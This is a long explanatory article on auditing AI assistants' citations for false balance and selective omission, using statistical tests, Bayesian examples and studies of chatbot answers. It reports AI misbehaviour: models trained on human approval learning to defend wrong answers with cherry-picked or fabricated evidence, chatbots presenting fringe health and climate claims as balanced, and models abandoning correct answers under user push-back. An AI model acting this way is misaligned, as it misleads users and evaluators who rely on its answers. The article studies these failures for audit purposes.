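# False balance and selective omission: what "one-sided" means when judging the evidence an AI cites

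## What an audit compares when it calls an answer one-sided

An AI assistant can mislead a reader even when every source it cites is real and supports the sentence beside it. It may leave out evidence that would have changed the reader's conclusion (selective omission) or give a weak position more room than the evidence warrants (false balance). Outside auditors usually look for these faults by sorting the citations into those for and against a claim, and they call the answer one-sided if the split leans too far one way. Judging whether it leans too far requires knowing what the split should have been, which a count of citations can't establish.

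Assistants that search the web now attach citations to most of what they write. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four generative search engines, which write an answer instead of only listing links, by submitting 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to each. Of the 2,848 answers, 91.2% had citations, and those answers averaged nine each. Few readers open the cited sources. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

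Citations affect what people believe even when they don't open them. In a randomised experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI summaries with and without reference links. The links raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and made some of them random. Trust rose with citations even when they were random, but it was lower when participants checked them.

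### Training on what people find convincing

Developers commonly train assistants on human judgements. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these picks, and the developer then adjusts the assistant to score well with it. If people pick the more convincing answer, training rewards answers for being convincing.

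OpenAI researchers raised this worry about citations when they built one of the first systems to work this way. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote passages, and it wrote its answer from those passages and used them as references. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

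WebGPT's references were there mainly to help the judges. Checking whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than researching the claim, and judges agree more often when they do it. But a judge who reads only the passages the model collected can't tell what evidence it left out. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their method "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" likely to persuade the judges, even where those references misrepresent the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. OpenAI repeated the warning when it announced the system and suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, as a possible remedy.

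Experiments since WebGPT support the worry about incentives. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human approval and had it answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. With a reward model built from ordinary chatbot preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the task itself, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. Their comments suggest this was partly because the model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence. The model was small and the evaluators were rushed, so the percentages probably don't apply to current assistants.

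Different kinds of judges seem to reward different things in a list of citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, gathered 12,652 votes from members of the public who compared two anonymous search assistants. Voters favoured answers with more citations. In a smaller sample where the researchers checked citations against claims, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who could open the cited papers. Those judges preferred fewer citations (by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation) and more diverse citations (by 1.8 points), where diversity meant how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources. Ten different papers that all support the same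 claim get the highest diversity score possible for ten citations, so even the experts' preference for diversity doesn't guarantee that both sides will appear.

### Stance, pool and reference

Here, an audit is an outside check of an assistant's answers, by people or another model, against a stated measure. An audit for one-sidedness starts by recording each cited source's stance, which is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a claim. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this three-way division, which is standard in research on stance, in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. Stance depends on the claim, so a paper that supports "this drug lowers blood pressure" may be neutral on "this drug prolongs life".

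Labelling takes judgement. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, uses a related label, political leaning. Its balance score is the difference between the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles in an answer's first three citations, divided by the number of articles among those three. The main analysis counts misinformation and conspiracy articles as neither left nor right, whatever their publisher's leaning, so the author reran the analysis with the publishers' ratings to check whether this choice drove the results.

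The pool is the set of sources that the assistant could have cited. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an audit needs one. The paper studies deep research agents, which are assistants that search in many rounds and then write a long report. An early document that supports a claim can lead such an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting documents and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Each citation in the report may be correct even though the set as a whole favors one side. To measure this, the researchers fix a pool of documents in advance and score each document from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. They then compare the average score of the documents the agent read with the average for the whole pool. The pool average is a target only for that pool, and the researchers don't claim that it matches the open web or the truth.

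Outside such experiments, the pool is hard to see. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) notes that a system can retrieve pages it never cites, write from memory, or attach citations after it has settled on an answer. Because the displayed list is not a record of the search, an auditor has to reconstruct the pool by other means.

The reference distribution, or reference for short, is the split of stances that the audit treats as correct. An answer is one-sided when its citations lean more towards one stance than the reference does. The term "one-sided" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the reference.

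Audits do not always state what split of pro and con statements they compare an answer with. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to nine public search and research systems and used a language model to label each statement in the answers as pro, con or neutral. It counts an answer as one-sided unless the answer contains both pro and con statements. By that rule, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot in its Think Deeper mode. The rule specifies no split, but it assumes that every debate question calls for at least one statement on each side, so an answer with thirty pro statements and one con statement passes.

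Yang and colleagues are more explicit. Their software sits between the search step and the writing step and aims to pass along two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, whatever the question, which makes the reference an equal split. *Super Research* (2026) lets the reference vary with the question. Its objectivity score rates how much support a report gives to a thesis A and its antithesis B, each from 0 to 10, and compares the ratings S with "ground-truth" support levels G:

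E = |S_A − G_A| + |S_B − G_B|, and score = max(0, 100 − 5E).

### Citations as random draws

Ten citations will rarely match a reference exactly, so an auditor needs a way to tell a real lean from chance. The simplest way is to treat the citations as random draws from the reference and calculate the probability of a split at least as extreme as the one observed.

Suppose the reference gives claim A a share p, and an answer has n citations that take a side, k of them for A. (Neutral citations drop out.) If each citation were an independent draw, the probability of getting exactly j citations for A would be

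P(j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The reference leads one to expect np citations for A. If k is higher than that, the auditor adds up P(j) for every j from k to n. If k is lower, the sum runs from 0 to k. When the total falls below 0.05, the auditor flags the answer.

The threshold of 0.05 is a convention. At that threshold, fair draws produce a false alarm in a given direction at most one time in twenty. An auditor who tests in whichever direction the answer leans takes that risk twice, so a stricter version of the test doubles the calculated probability to compensate.

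Real citations are not independent draws, as the self-reinforcing searches described by Xiao and colleagues show. A low probability is therefore evidence that the split differs from the reference by more than independent draws would explain, but it doesn't identify the cause. The lean could come from the search engine's ranking, the wording of the question, or training on human approval. Against an equal split, the test also can't flag a single answer from its first three citations alone, because even three that all support A have a probability of 0.125.

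### Two answers and four references

Suppose an invented question has two rival claims, A and B. The pool holds 100 pages, 70 for A and 30 for B. Claim A has 95% of the weight of evidence, meaning how strongly the evidence favours it once someone has judged the studies together for quality and independence. Among experts, 97% accept A. An auditor could compare an answer with any of four references: an equal split (50:50), the count of available sources (70:30), the weight of evidence (95:5) or expert consensus (97:3). This section uses them only as values of p, and later sections examine what each is worth.

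Answer 1 cites ten sources for A and none for B. No split could lean further towards A, so the sum has a single term, p^10. This is 0.5^10, or 0.001, against the equal split and 0.7^10, or 0.028, against the count, both below 0.05. It is 0.95^10, or 0.60, against the weight of evidence and 0.97^10, or 0.74, against expert consensus. Ten out of ten is the most likely result under either of these last two references.

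Answer 2 cites seven sources for A and three for B. Under an equal split, the expected number for A is five, and the probability of seven or more is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024, or 0.17. Under the count, the expected number is seven, exactly what the answer cites, and the probability of seven or more is about 0.65. Under the weight of evidence, the expected number is 9.5, so by this standard the answer cites too many sources for B. The probabilities of zero, one and two citations for B are 0.599, 0.315 and 0.075, so the probability of three or more is about 0.012. Under expert consensus, the probability of three or more citations for B is 0.003.

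| Reference | Share for A | Answer 1: ten for A, none for B | Answer 2: seven for A, three for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 0.001: fails, too much A | 0.17: passes |
| Count of sources | 70% | 0.028: fails, too much A | about 0.65: passes |
| Weight of evidence | 95% | 0.60: passes | 0.012: fails, too much B |
| Expert consensus | 97% | 0.74: passes | 0.003: fails, too much B |

The two answers get opposite verdicts in every row. The statistics don't determine which reference to use. The formula is the same in all eight cells, and the only number that differs from row to row is p, which the auditor has to get from outside the statistics.

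Technical refinements matter much less, and can change only one of the eight verdicts, Answer 1's failure against the count. The stricter test doubles the probability from 0.028 to 0.056, so the answer passes. If the auditor also accounts for the assistant citing ten pages without repeats, the probability before doubling is 0.023, and the answer fails again at 0.046.

Longer lists don't remove the disagreement either. Thirty citations in the same proportions as Answer 2, 21 for A and nine for B, would also fail against the equal split (0.02) but still pass against the count. With more citations, a smaller departure from either reference's split is enough to fail an answer.

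An answer with ten citations passes against the equal split if two to eight of them support A, against the count if five to nine do, against the weight of evidence if eight to ten do, and against expert consensus if nine or ten do. No mix passes against all four, because the ranges for the equal split and expert consensus do not overlap. An auditor who chooses the reference after seeing the answer can therefore always find one that the answer fails. A developer with the same freedom can find one that it passes, as long as at least two of the ten citations support A.

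The references also differ in how much omission the test can detect. An answer that cites only A fails against the equal split once it has five citations, and against the count once it has nine, which is the average in *Synthetic Sources?*. It would need 59 citations to fail against the weight of evidence and 99 to fail against expert consensus. An auditor who uses either of the last two references will almost never catch an ordinary answer that leaves B out, even if the reader needed the missing page.

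A different statistic would not help, because the ranking of the two answers would still depend on the ground truth that someone supplies. Suppose an auditor reads the shares in the example as support ratings out of ten and applies the formula from *Super Research*. If the ground-truth levels are 9.5 and 0.5, Answer 1 scores 95 and Answer 2 scores 75. If the levels are 5 and 5, the ranking reverses, with Answer 1 scoring 50 and Answer 2 scoring 80.

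Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with real data in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*. In the week before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, they sent neutral queries from five countries to search engines and chatbots, such as "who should I vote for", and counted how often the results mentioned each political family. They counted mentions rather than citations, but the comparison works the same way. They asked what the right distribution would be, and tested the mentions against a uniform split, the 2019 election results, current polls and the share of news coverage.

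The choice of reference did not change the verdict for Google. It mentioned the radical right more than any of the references would predict, by 32 percentage points against past results, 30 against polls and 17 against media coverage. The choice did change the verdict for ChatGPT, although the European part of the study had only 128 answers from two chatbots. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would predict, but not more than media coverage would, because the media in most of the countries already gave those parties more attention than their share of the vote. Whether ChatGPT was biased towards them therefore depends on whether its answers should reflect voter support or media coverage.

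## Selective omission and false balance as opposite errors

The split between citations for and against a claim matters because it affects what readers believe, and the two errors are easiest to define by their effect on a reader who assumes that an answer includes all the evidence there is. Selective omission leaves this reader surer of a claim than they would be after seeing all the evidence, while false balance leaves them less sure and closer to thinking that the question could go either way.

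Because the definitions depend on what the reader ends up believing, leaving out studies can produce either error. If six studies support one side and two support the other, an assistant that cites only the six leaves the reader with too little doubt, which is selective omission. Citing two from each side omits four studies rather than two, but the error is false balance because the reader is left with too much doubt. False balance can also occur when an answer cites all eight studies and then concludes that experts are divided.

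### Eight studies, shown and hidden

A small calculation gives the size of each error. Suppose eight independent studies have tested whether A or B is true. A result for A is three times as likely if A is true as if B is true, and a result for B is three times as likely if B is true. The reader starts with no preference, at odds of 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, every study for A multiplies the odds on A by three and every study for B divides them by three. With a studies for A and b for B,

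odds on A = 3^(a − b), and probability of A = 3^(a − b) / (3^(a − b) + 1).

If six studies favour A and two favour B, the odds on A are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. An assistant that omits B's two studies raises the reader's odds to 729 to 1, or 99.9%. An assistant that shows two studies from each side brings the reader back to 50%.

If the studies instead split four to four, the evidence leaves the question open, at 50%. If the assistant then hides B's four studies, the reader's odds become 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence in A. That is as confident as someone who has seen all eight studies in a six-to-two split.

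| Studies for A and B | Probability of A on all the evidence | Error from hiding B's studies | Error from showing equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 99.9% | 0.1 points too high | 49.9 points too low |
| 6 and 2 | 98.8% | 1.1 points too high | 48.8 points too low |
| 5 and 3 | 90.0% | 9.6 points too high | 40.0 points too low |
| 4 and 4 | 50.0% | 48.8 points too high | none |

Omission therefore does the most harm when the evidence is close, while false balance does the most harm when the evidence strongly favors one side. An auditor with limited time could look for omission mainly on open questions and for false balance mainly on settled ones.

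The exception is when the assistant hides the stronger side, which the table doesn't cover. If it hides A's six studies and shows B's two, the reader ends up at 10% for A when the right figure is 98.8%. This 88.8-point error, on a lopsided question, is larger than any in the table.

Measuring an omission in percentage points can also understate its harm. Suppose A is the claim that a drug is safe, and a patient will refuse the drug if the chance of serious harm is above 1%. With six studies against two, that chance is 1 in 82, or 1.2%, so the patient refuses. If the assistant hides the two unfavourable studies, the chance appears to be 1 in 730, or 0.14%, and the patient takes the drug. The omission changes the patient's belief by only about one percentage point, but it reverses the decision. The two studies are therefore material evidence, meaning evidence that would change a competent reader's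 conclusion or confidence.

### Short answers, duplicates and minority views

Every answer leaves something out, and brevity alone isn't selective omission. If an assistant cited one good review and wrote that six of the eight studies favour A, the reader would reach 98.8% from that single citation.

Shortening the list itself is harder to do well. Citing three studies for A and one for B keeps the original proportion, but a reader who assumes those four are the whole record gets odds of 9 to 1 for A, or 90%. Citing four for A and none for B gives odds of 81 to 1, which matches the full record because the two omitted studies for A cancel the two for B. A one-sided list can therefore leave a reader with a more accurate belief than a proportionate one.

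The one-sided list still has a drawback. If its reader later finds B's two studies, they seem to be new evidence, and the reader's confidence drops to 96.4% after one and 90% after both. Someone who saw all eight studies has already counted those two, so their confidence stays at 98.8%.

Including duplicate reports of a study can mislead readers, while leaving them out does no harm. Suppose five news articles report one of B's two studies. An assistant that cites all five articles, along with B's other study, seems to have six sources for B against A's six. A reader who mistakes each source for a separate study ends up at 50%.

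Similarly, a study with fabricated data is not evidence for either claim, so it should not change the odds. If one of B's two studies is fabricated, the correct odds on A are 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, and an assistant that leaves the study out has omitted nothing material. It may still be better to mention the study and explain what is wrong with it, because the reader may well come across it elsewhere.

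An answer can also mention a minority view without false balance if it explains how weak the view's support is. It can set out B's argument at length, describe both of its studies and still leave the reader at 98.8%, as long as it also reports the six studies on the other side. Such answers may also be more persuasive than one-sided ones. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a study of corrections to health misinformation, found a modest advantage for two-sided messages.

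### Readers who expect selection

So far the reader has not suspected any omission. A reader who knows that eight studies exist, and that the assistant cites only those supporting A, can correct for it. If the assistant cites six studies, this reader can infer that the other two went against A, and the probability returns to 98.8%.

Readers seldom know how many studies exist, though, and the right discount depends heavily on that number. Suppose the assistant decided to argue for A before it searched, perhaps because the user's question assumed A, and stops after finding six studies for A. A reader who knows this can infer from the six citations only that the pool held at least six such studies. Suppose also that each study favours the true claim with probability 3/4, which gives the same 3 to 1 ratio as before.

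In a pool of eight, the chance of at least six studies for A is 68% if A is true and 0.4% if B is true, so the reader can still be 99.4% sure of A. In a pool of 20, at least six are almost certain if A is true, but the chance is also 38% if B is true, so the reader should be only 72% sure. In a pool of 40, the chance of at least six if B is true rises to 96%. The reader should then be only 51% sure of A, barely above the starting point, even though all six citations are real and accurate.

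Readers can also err by suspecting an honest assistant. If only six studies exist and all of them favour A, the reader should be 99.9% sure of A. A reader who assumes the assistant selectively picked those six from a pool of 20 will be only 72% sure.

Suspicion doesn't help against false balance. Suppose a reader knows that an assistant always shows two studies from each side, much as the software built by Yang and colleagues aims to do. The reader can then infer only that each side has at least two studies. The display is the same whether the full record is six to two, four to four or two to six, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%. To change it, the assistant would have to give the full count or describe the weight of evidence.

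Ordinary readers show little sign of applying such discounts to AI answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted broken links as much as working ones, so they are unlikely to have been estimating the size of the pool.

### What false balance does to readers

Much of the research on false balance concerns journalism, where giving both sides is a professional norm. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They concluded that the norm of balance had helped to make popular discussion of global warming diverge from scientific discussion. In a news release on ScienceBlog, Maxwell Boykoff said that the papers had given opposing views equal time and so played down scientists' understanding of the human role in warming.

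The study was a content analysis, so it classified what the newspapers printed and couldn't measure what readers came to believe. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that the study had found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but argued that, in judging what newspapers should have treated as agreed, it confused what the science says with what ought to be done. Boykoff and Boykoff had written of general agreement among scientists that "mandatory and immediate action" was needed.

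That objection also matters for audits of AI answers. Evidence can answer whether humans are warming the planet, but whether governments should make emission cuts mandatory also depends on how people value costs, risks and freedom. An article that gives both sides of the policy debate isn't creating false balance about the cause of warming. An auditor who gives a whole answer one stance label on "climate change" will confuse the two questions.

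Koehler (2016) tested the effect of false balance on readers experimentally in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* A control group saw a complete count of how many experts on a panel favoured each side of an issue. Another group saw the same count plus comments from two experts who disagreed with each other. The count alone was enough to judge how far the panel agreed, so the comments should not have changed readers' judgement of that agreement.

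Koehler found that readers of the comments were worse at telling apart different levels of agreement among the experts. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, they were about one-third less likely to believe that there was a consensus. Koehler told the magazine that the distortion can occur "even when precise numerical information is presented" about the whole range of expert opinion. The experiment measured readers' beliefs about what experts think rather than their beliefs about the issue itself.

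This is a problem for auditing answers by their content alone. Koehler's participants had the full count and were still less able to see agreement where it existed, although by the calculation above the full count should lead readers to the right belief, whatever else the answer quotes. An AI answer could report that six of eight studies favour A, quote one researcher from each side, and mislead many readers without omitting or misstating anything.

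In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, showed people contrarian opinions on climate change, either alone or paired with a consensus opinion as in a balanced news story. The contrarian opinions lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when paired with the consensus opinion. The contrarian source's expertise did not change this pattern, so warning readers that a dissenting source is not a climate scientist might help less than one would hope.

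A statement about the weight of evidence did help. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* reports that participants who read that experts broadly agree on climate change gave less weight to the people who deny it. The researchers called such statements a promising way for journalists to report fringe views without making a consensus look controversial. University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* names the BBC among the news organisations that already indicate where most expert opinion lies when they present conflicting views.

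Koehler's result is compatible with this one because the experiments made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp found that a weight-of-evidence statement helps people who have read opposing views. Koehler's participants already had a count of experts, which is a precise statement of where opinion lies, and seeing opposing views still did harm. Together, the results suggest that a weight-of-evidence statement repairs part of the harm but that leaving out the staged disagreement would prevent more of it.

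The wording and position of the statement may also matter. Imundo and Rapp's participants read a general statement about consensus after the opposing views, while Koehler's participants had to interpret numbers. Neither experiment used answers from an AI assistant, whose readers usually asked the question themselves and may already lean towards an answer.

### False balance in chatbot answers

Chatbots can produce false balance without following a journalistic norm. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that set scientific findings on climate change against the claims of people who play down the risks. When asked again a few days later, Grok wrote that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water" and rejected both the view that everyone will die and the view that warming is a hoax.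 The scientific consensus is neither of those extremes, but a reader could conclude from such an answer that the truth lies halfway between scientists and those who reject their findings.

A few answers from one chatbot are only anecdotal, but Nicholas Tiller and colleagues ran a larger test, published in BMJ Open in April 2026. They asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for a total of 250 answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each category rated the answers and judged 49.6% of them problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

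The raters called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment, or to harm if the person followed it without professional guidance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they scored accuracy and completeness and paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. An answer could therefore count toward the 49.6% for leaving out a warning as well as for giving a weak claim too much room, so the figure is not a rate of false balance.

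HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* reports one example of what the researchers called false balance. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, the chatbots often warned that these lacked proof, but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some also directed users to clinics that offer them.

This case is hard to classify because the chatbot listed alternatives at the user's request and said that the evidence for them was weak. By the belief-based definition, the answer is false balance only if readers come away thinking that the alternatives are closer to chemotherapy in effectiveness than they are. Koehler's result suggests that a warning followed by a page of options could well have that effect. Including a clinic's address probably strengthens it, because people don't usually expect directions to a treatment that doesn't work.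 But the raters judged the answers by reading them and didn't test what patients concluded.

The form of the question made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list of several items, accounted for 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers but only 51 of the 126 that the raters found unproblematic. A list tends to give every item about the same space, however strong or weak the evidence for it, so the format may encourage false balance. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, gave the chatbots fewer chances to add weak claims beside strong ones.

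The study's choice of questions limits what it implies about current assistants. Tiller and colleagues wrote them to push the models towards misinformation, and acknowledged that this may have overstated how common problems are. Tiller defended the approach by pointing out that people who already believe in raw milk, for example, will word their questions accordingly.

The answers are also old. The team collected them in February 2025 from versions that, according to Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, ranged from ChatGPT 3.5, released in November 2022, to Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3. Developers have replaced all of these several times since, so the study is better evidence of how false balance arises than of how often it occurs now.

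### When the user disagrees

Tiller's questions were slanted, but the chatbots answered each one without further pressure. Assistants may also change a good answer to please a user who doubts it, which researchers call sycophancy. On a settled question, a natural way to do this would be to present the consensus as one view among several, which is false balance.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this retreat in three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others stated a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question's content fixed while varying the user's attitude (neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical), and collected 135,000 answers. The main measure was how often an answer used phrases that assert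 the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as equals.

In single exchanges about climate, no model shifted to false balance when the user was sceptical. Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its hedging and false-balance phrases hardly changed. An independent judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers rated the one written for the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of cases. Qwen's answers also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's barely changed.

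Compared with its answers to a neutral user, Llama asserted the consensus more when a sceptical user stated a climate myth (+0.133) but less when a sceptical user stated a vaccine myth (−0.050). The drop on vaccines is small, and it was not a general weakness of small models, since Qwen behaved about the same on vaccines as on climate. But a test on climate questions alone would have missed the problem.

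Longer conversations changed the climate result as well. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Llama's average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score on established facts fell by 0.38 and its score on rebutting myths rose by 0.50. On some factual questions it dropped from the strongest level of assertion to the weakest. Cheon tested few questions in this part and doesn't treat the figures as precise. Even so, the finding that models do not retreat is better supported for single exchanges than for conversations.

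To examine why the models differed, Cheon also trained a simple classifier on each one's internal activity to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. At the best layer, the classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon infers that Mistral's answers held steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism, and regards this as accidental robustness. Over five turns, Mistral did start to react, by becoming more assertive.

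Counting phrases can miss false balance, because an answer can cite two studies on each side of a lopsided question without using any of the usual both-sides wording. Cheon's results are more about the tone and firmness of the answers than about which evidence the models would have presented.

Larger models from 2025 did well on vaccine myths in a smaller test. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths under two user framings, one of which presented the user as a convinced believer. All the models rejected the misinformation every time, and medical experts rated the answers highly for accuracy. But the answers to convinced believers were harder to read, and the researchers did not test whether the answers changed people's beliefs.

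A report by UNESCO and University College London, presented in November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference, reached a much less reassuring conclusion about climate questions. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes how the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model backed down on some answers. Under pressure, a few endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

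*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the changed answers shifted at the first sign of disagreement, before the user offered any evidence, real or invented. The best models had started at 88% to 96% accuracy on textbook-style climate questions, so most correct answers probably survived.

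The results probably differ from Cheon's more because of the tests than the models. Cheon's sceptic expressed doubt while asking the question, before the model had given any answer. The UNESCO researchers waited for a correct answer and then attacked it, so the model had to either repeat itself or agree with the user. They also scored answers as right or wrong, whereas Cheon measured how firmly the answers were worded. A model that firmly states the consensus in its first answer could therefore pass Cheon's test but still fail UNESCO's if it abandons that position in the next turn.

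Giving way completely is also a worse error than false balance. If a model falls back on "scientists disagree" when the record is six to two, the reader's confidence in the better-supported claim drops from 98.8% to 50%. If the model agrees with the false claim, that confidence drops below 50%, as it would if the model hid the stronger side's evidence. An audit that covers only the model's first answer will miss both errors.

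False balance could also arise without pressure from the user, because an assistant can't present the sides in proportion if it can't tell which side a study supports. The report also found that even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a scientific claim. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports the same result.

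Suppose that, in the example, a model reads three studies in four correctly and reverses the rest. On average, it will assign 4.5 of A's six studies to A and 1.5 to B, and 1.5 of B's two studies to B and 0.5 to A. The record then looks like five against three, which gives 90% instead of the correct 98.8%. If the model mistakes a quarter of the studies for neutral ones instead, the record looks like 4.5 against 1.5, which gives 96.4%. In both cases, random misreading moves the figure for a lopsided record towards 50%, while an evenly divided record still looks even on average. An auditor who uses a model to label stances would introduce the same distortion into the audit.

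### Omission that defends a wrong answer

A rater can often spot false balance from the answer alone. To spot selective omission, the rater must know what the answer left out, which requires either a good knowledge of the literature or a fixed pool of documents to compare the answer with.

Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using questions about long passages, where they knew the right answers and had all the evidence in one place. Their model learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked evidence. An assistant that does this will usually have to leave out the stronger side, and in the example that omission moves the reader from 98.8% to 10%. The incentive they studied still exists wherever developers train models on human approval.

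Omission can also happen without this incentive, through the self-reinforcing searches that Xiao and colleagues described in 2026. The harm depends on which document the agent opens first. If it opens one of A's six studies, it may collect all six and stop, and its reader will be about one point too confident. If it opens one of B's two, it may collect both and stop, and its reader will be wrong by nearly 89 points. A rule like DeepTRACE's, which checks only whether both sides appear, would give the two answers the same mark.

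## Counting the available sources

An auditor who has a fixed pool of the sources an assistant could have cited can spot omissions that can't be seen in the answer alone. The simplest method is to treat the split in the pool as the correct split for the citations. If 70% of the sources in the pool support a claim, about 70% of the assistant's citations should support it too.

Once someone has fixed the pool of sources and labelled it, a program can count the sources in thousands of answers at almost no cost, and a second auditor with the same labels will get the same results. The auditor also doesn't have to decide who is right. That matters when a regulator or a company audits answers about a political dispute, because the losing side would reject any verdict based on the auditor's opinion.

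### A fairness measure for search results

*Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) makes a detailed version of this comparison for search engines. It adapts measures that computer scientists use to check whether a ranked list treats a group unfairly, such as women in a job site's list of candidates. Instead of a group of people, it considers the pages that express a particular view. A ranking is fair in this sense, called statistical parity, if a page's viewpoint has no effect on its position.

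Their running example is a search for "Should zoos exist?". Someone labels each result from −3 (strongly against zoos) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for neutral pages, and picks a viewpoint to protect, such as opposition to zoos. A program then takes the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, and each time compares the share of opposing pages so far with their share in the whole list. Differences near the top count for more, because users pay most attention there. The program adds up the differences and scales the total so that the most unfair order scores 1:

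score = (1/Z) × Σ |s_i − s| / log₂(i + 1), summed over i from 1 to N.

Here s_i is the share of opposing pages in the top i results, s is their share in all N results, and Z is the total for the most unfair order.

Suppose a search returns ten pages and three oppose zoos, so s is 0.3. If the search engine ranks those three last, the difference is 0.3 at each of the first seven ranks and then shrinks to zero, for a discounted total of 1.17. The most unfair order puts the three opposing pages first, for a total of 1.95. Ranking them last therefore scores 1.17/1.95, or 0.60.

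This calculation uses the returned list as its target, so it can detect bias in the order of the pages but not in which pages were included. If all ten pages supported zoos, s_i and s would both be zero at every rank, and the measure would show no bias even if the search engine had left out a hundred opposing pages.

Draws and colleagues tested several such measures on simulated rankings of 700 labels, with 1,000 rankings for each of 21 degrees of bias. Scores rose with the bias, as they should. But when the bias against opposing pages was strongest, the average score was about 0.85 if those pages made up 43% of the list and only about 0.55 if they made up 26%. Bias is therefore harder to detect when the pages ranked low are a small minority than when they are a large one. The simulation also assumed that every label was correct, but the researchers warned that both software and paid labellers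 make mistakes, and that a single page, such as a debate forum, may contain every viewpoint.

Later studies have used measures of this kind to design experiments. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) used two viewpoint-bias scores to build result pages, with 40 arrangements for each level of bias, and tested whether people who see more biased pages click on a narrower range of views. Xiao and colleagues also used the pool of sources as the target in their test of AI agents, but they chose the pool themselves, which an auditor of a public assistant usually can't do.

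### Which list is the pool?

Outside the laboratory, the pool is usually whatever a search engine returned for one wording of a question. In *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay (2025) followed a search by Consensus, an AI tool that finds and summarises academic papers. The tool ran 20 queries, which returned 1,004 hits, and found 43 more papers by following citations. It then removed 333 papers that were duplicates or had no abstract and 141 with low relevance scores, and selected 50 of the remaining 573 for its report.

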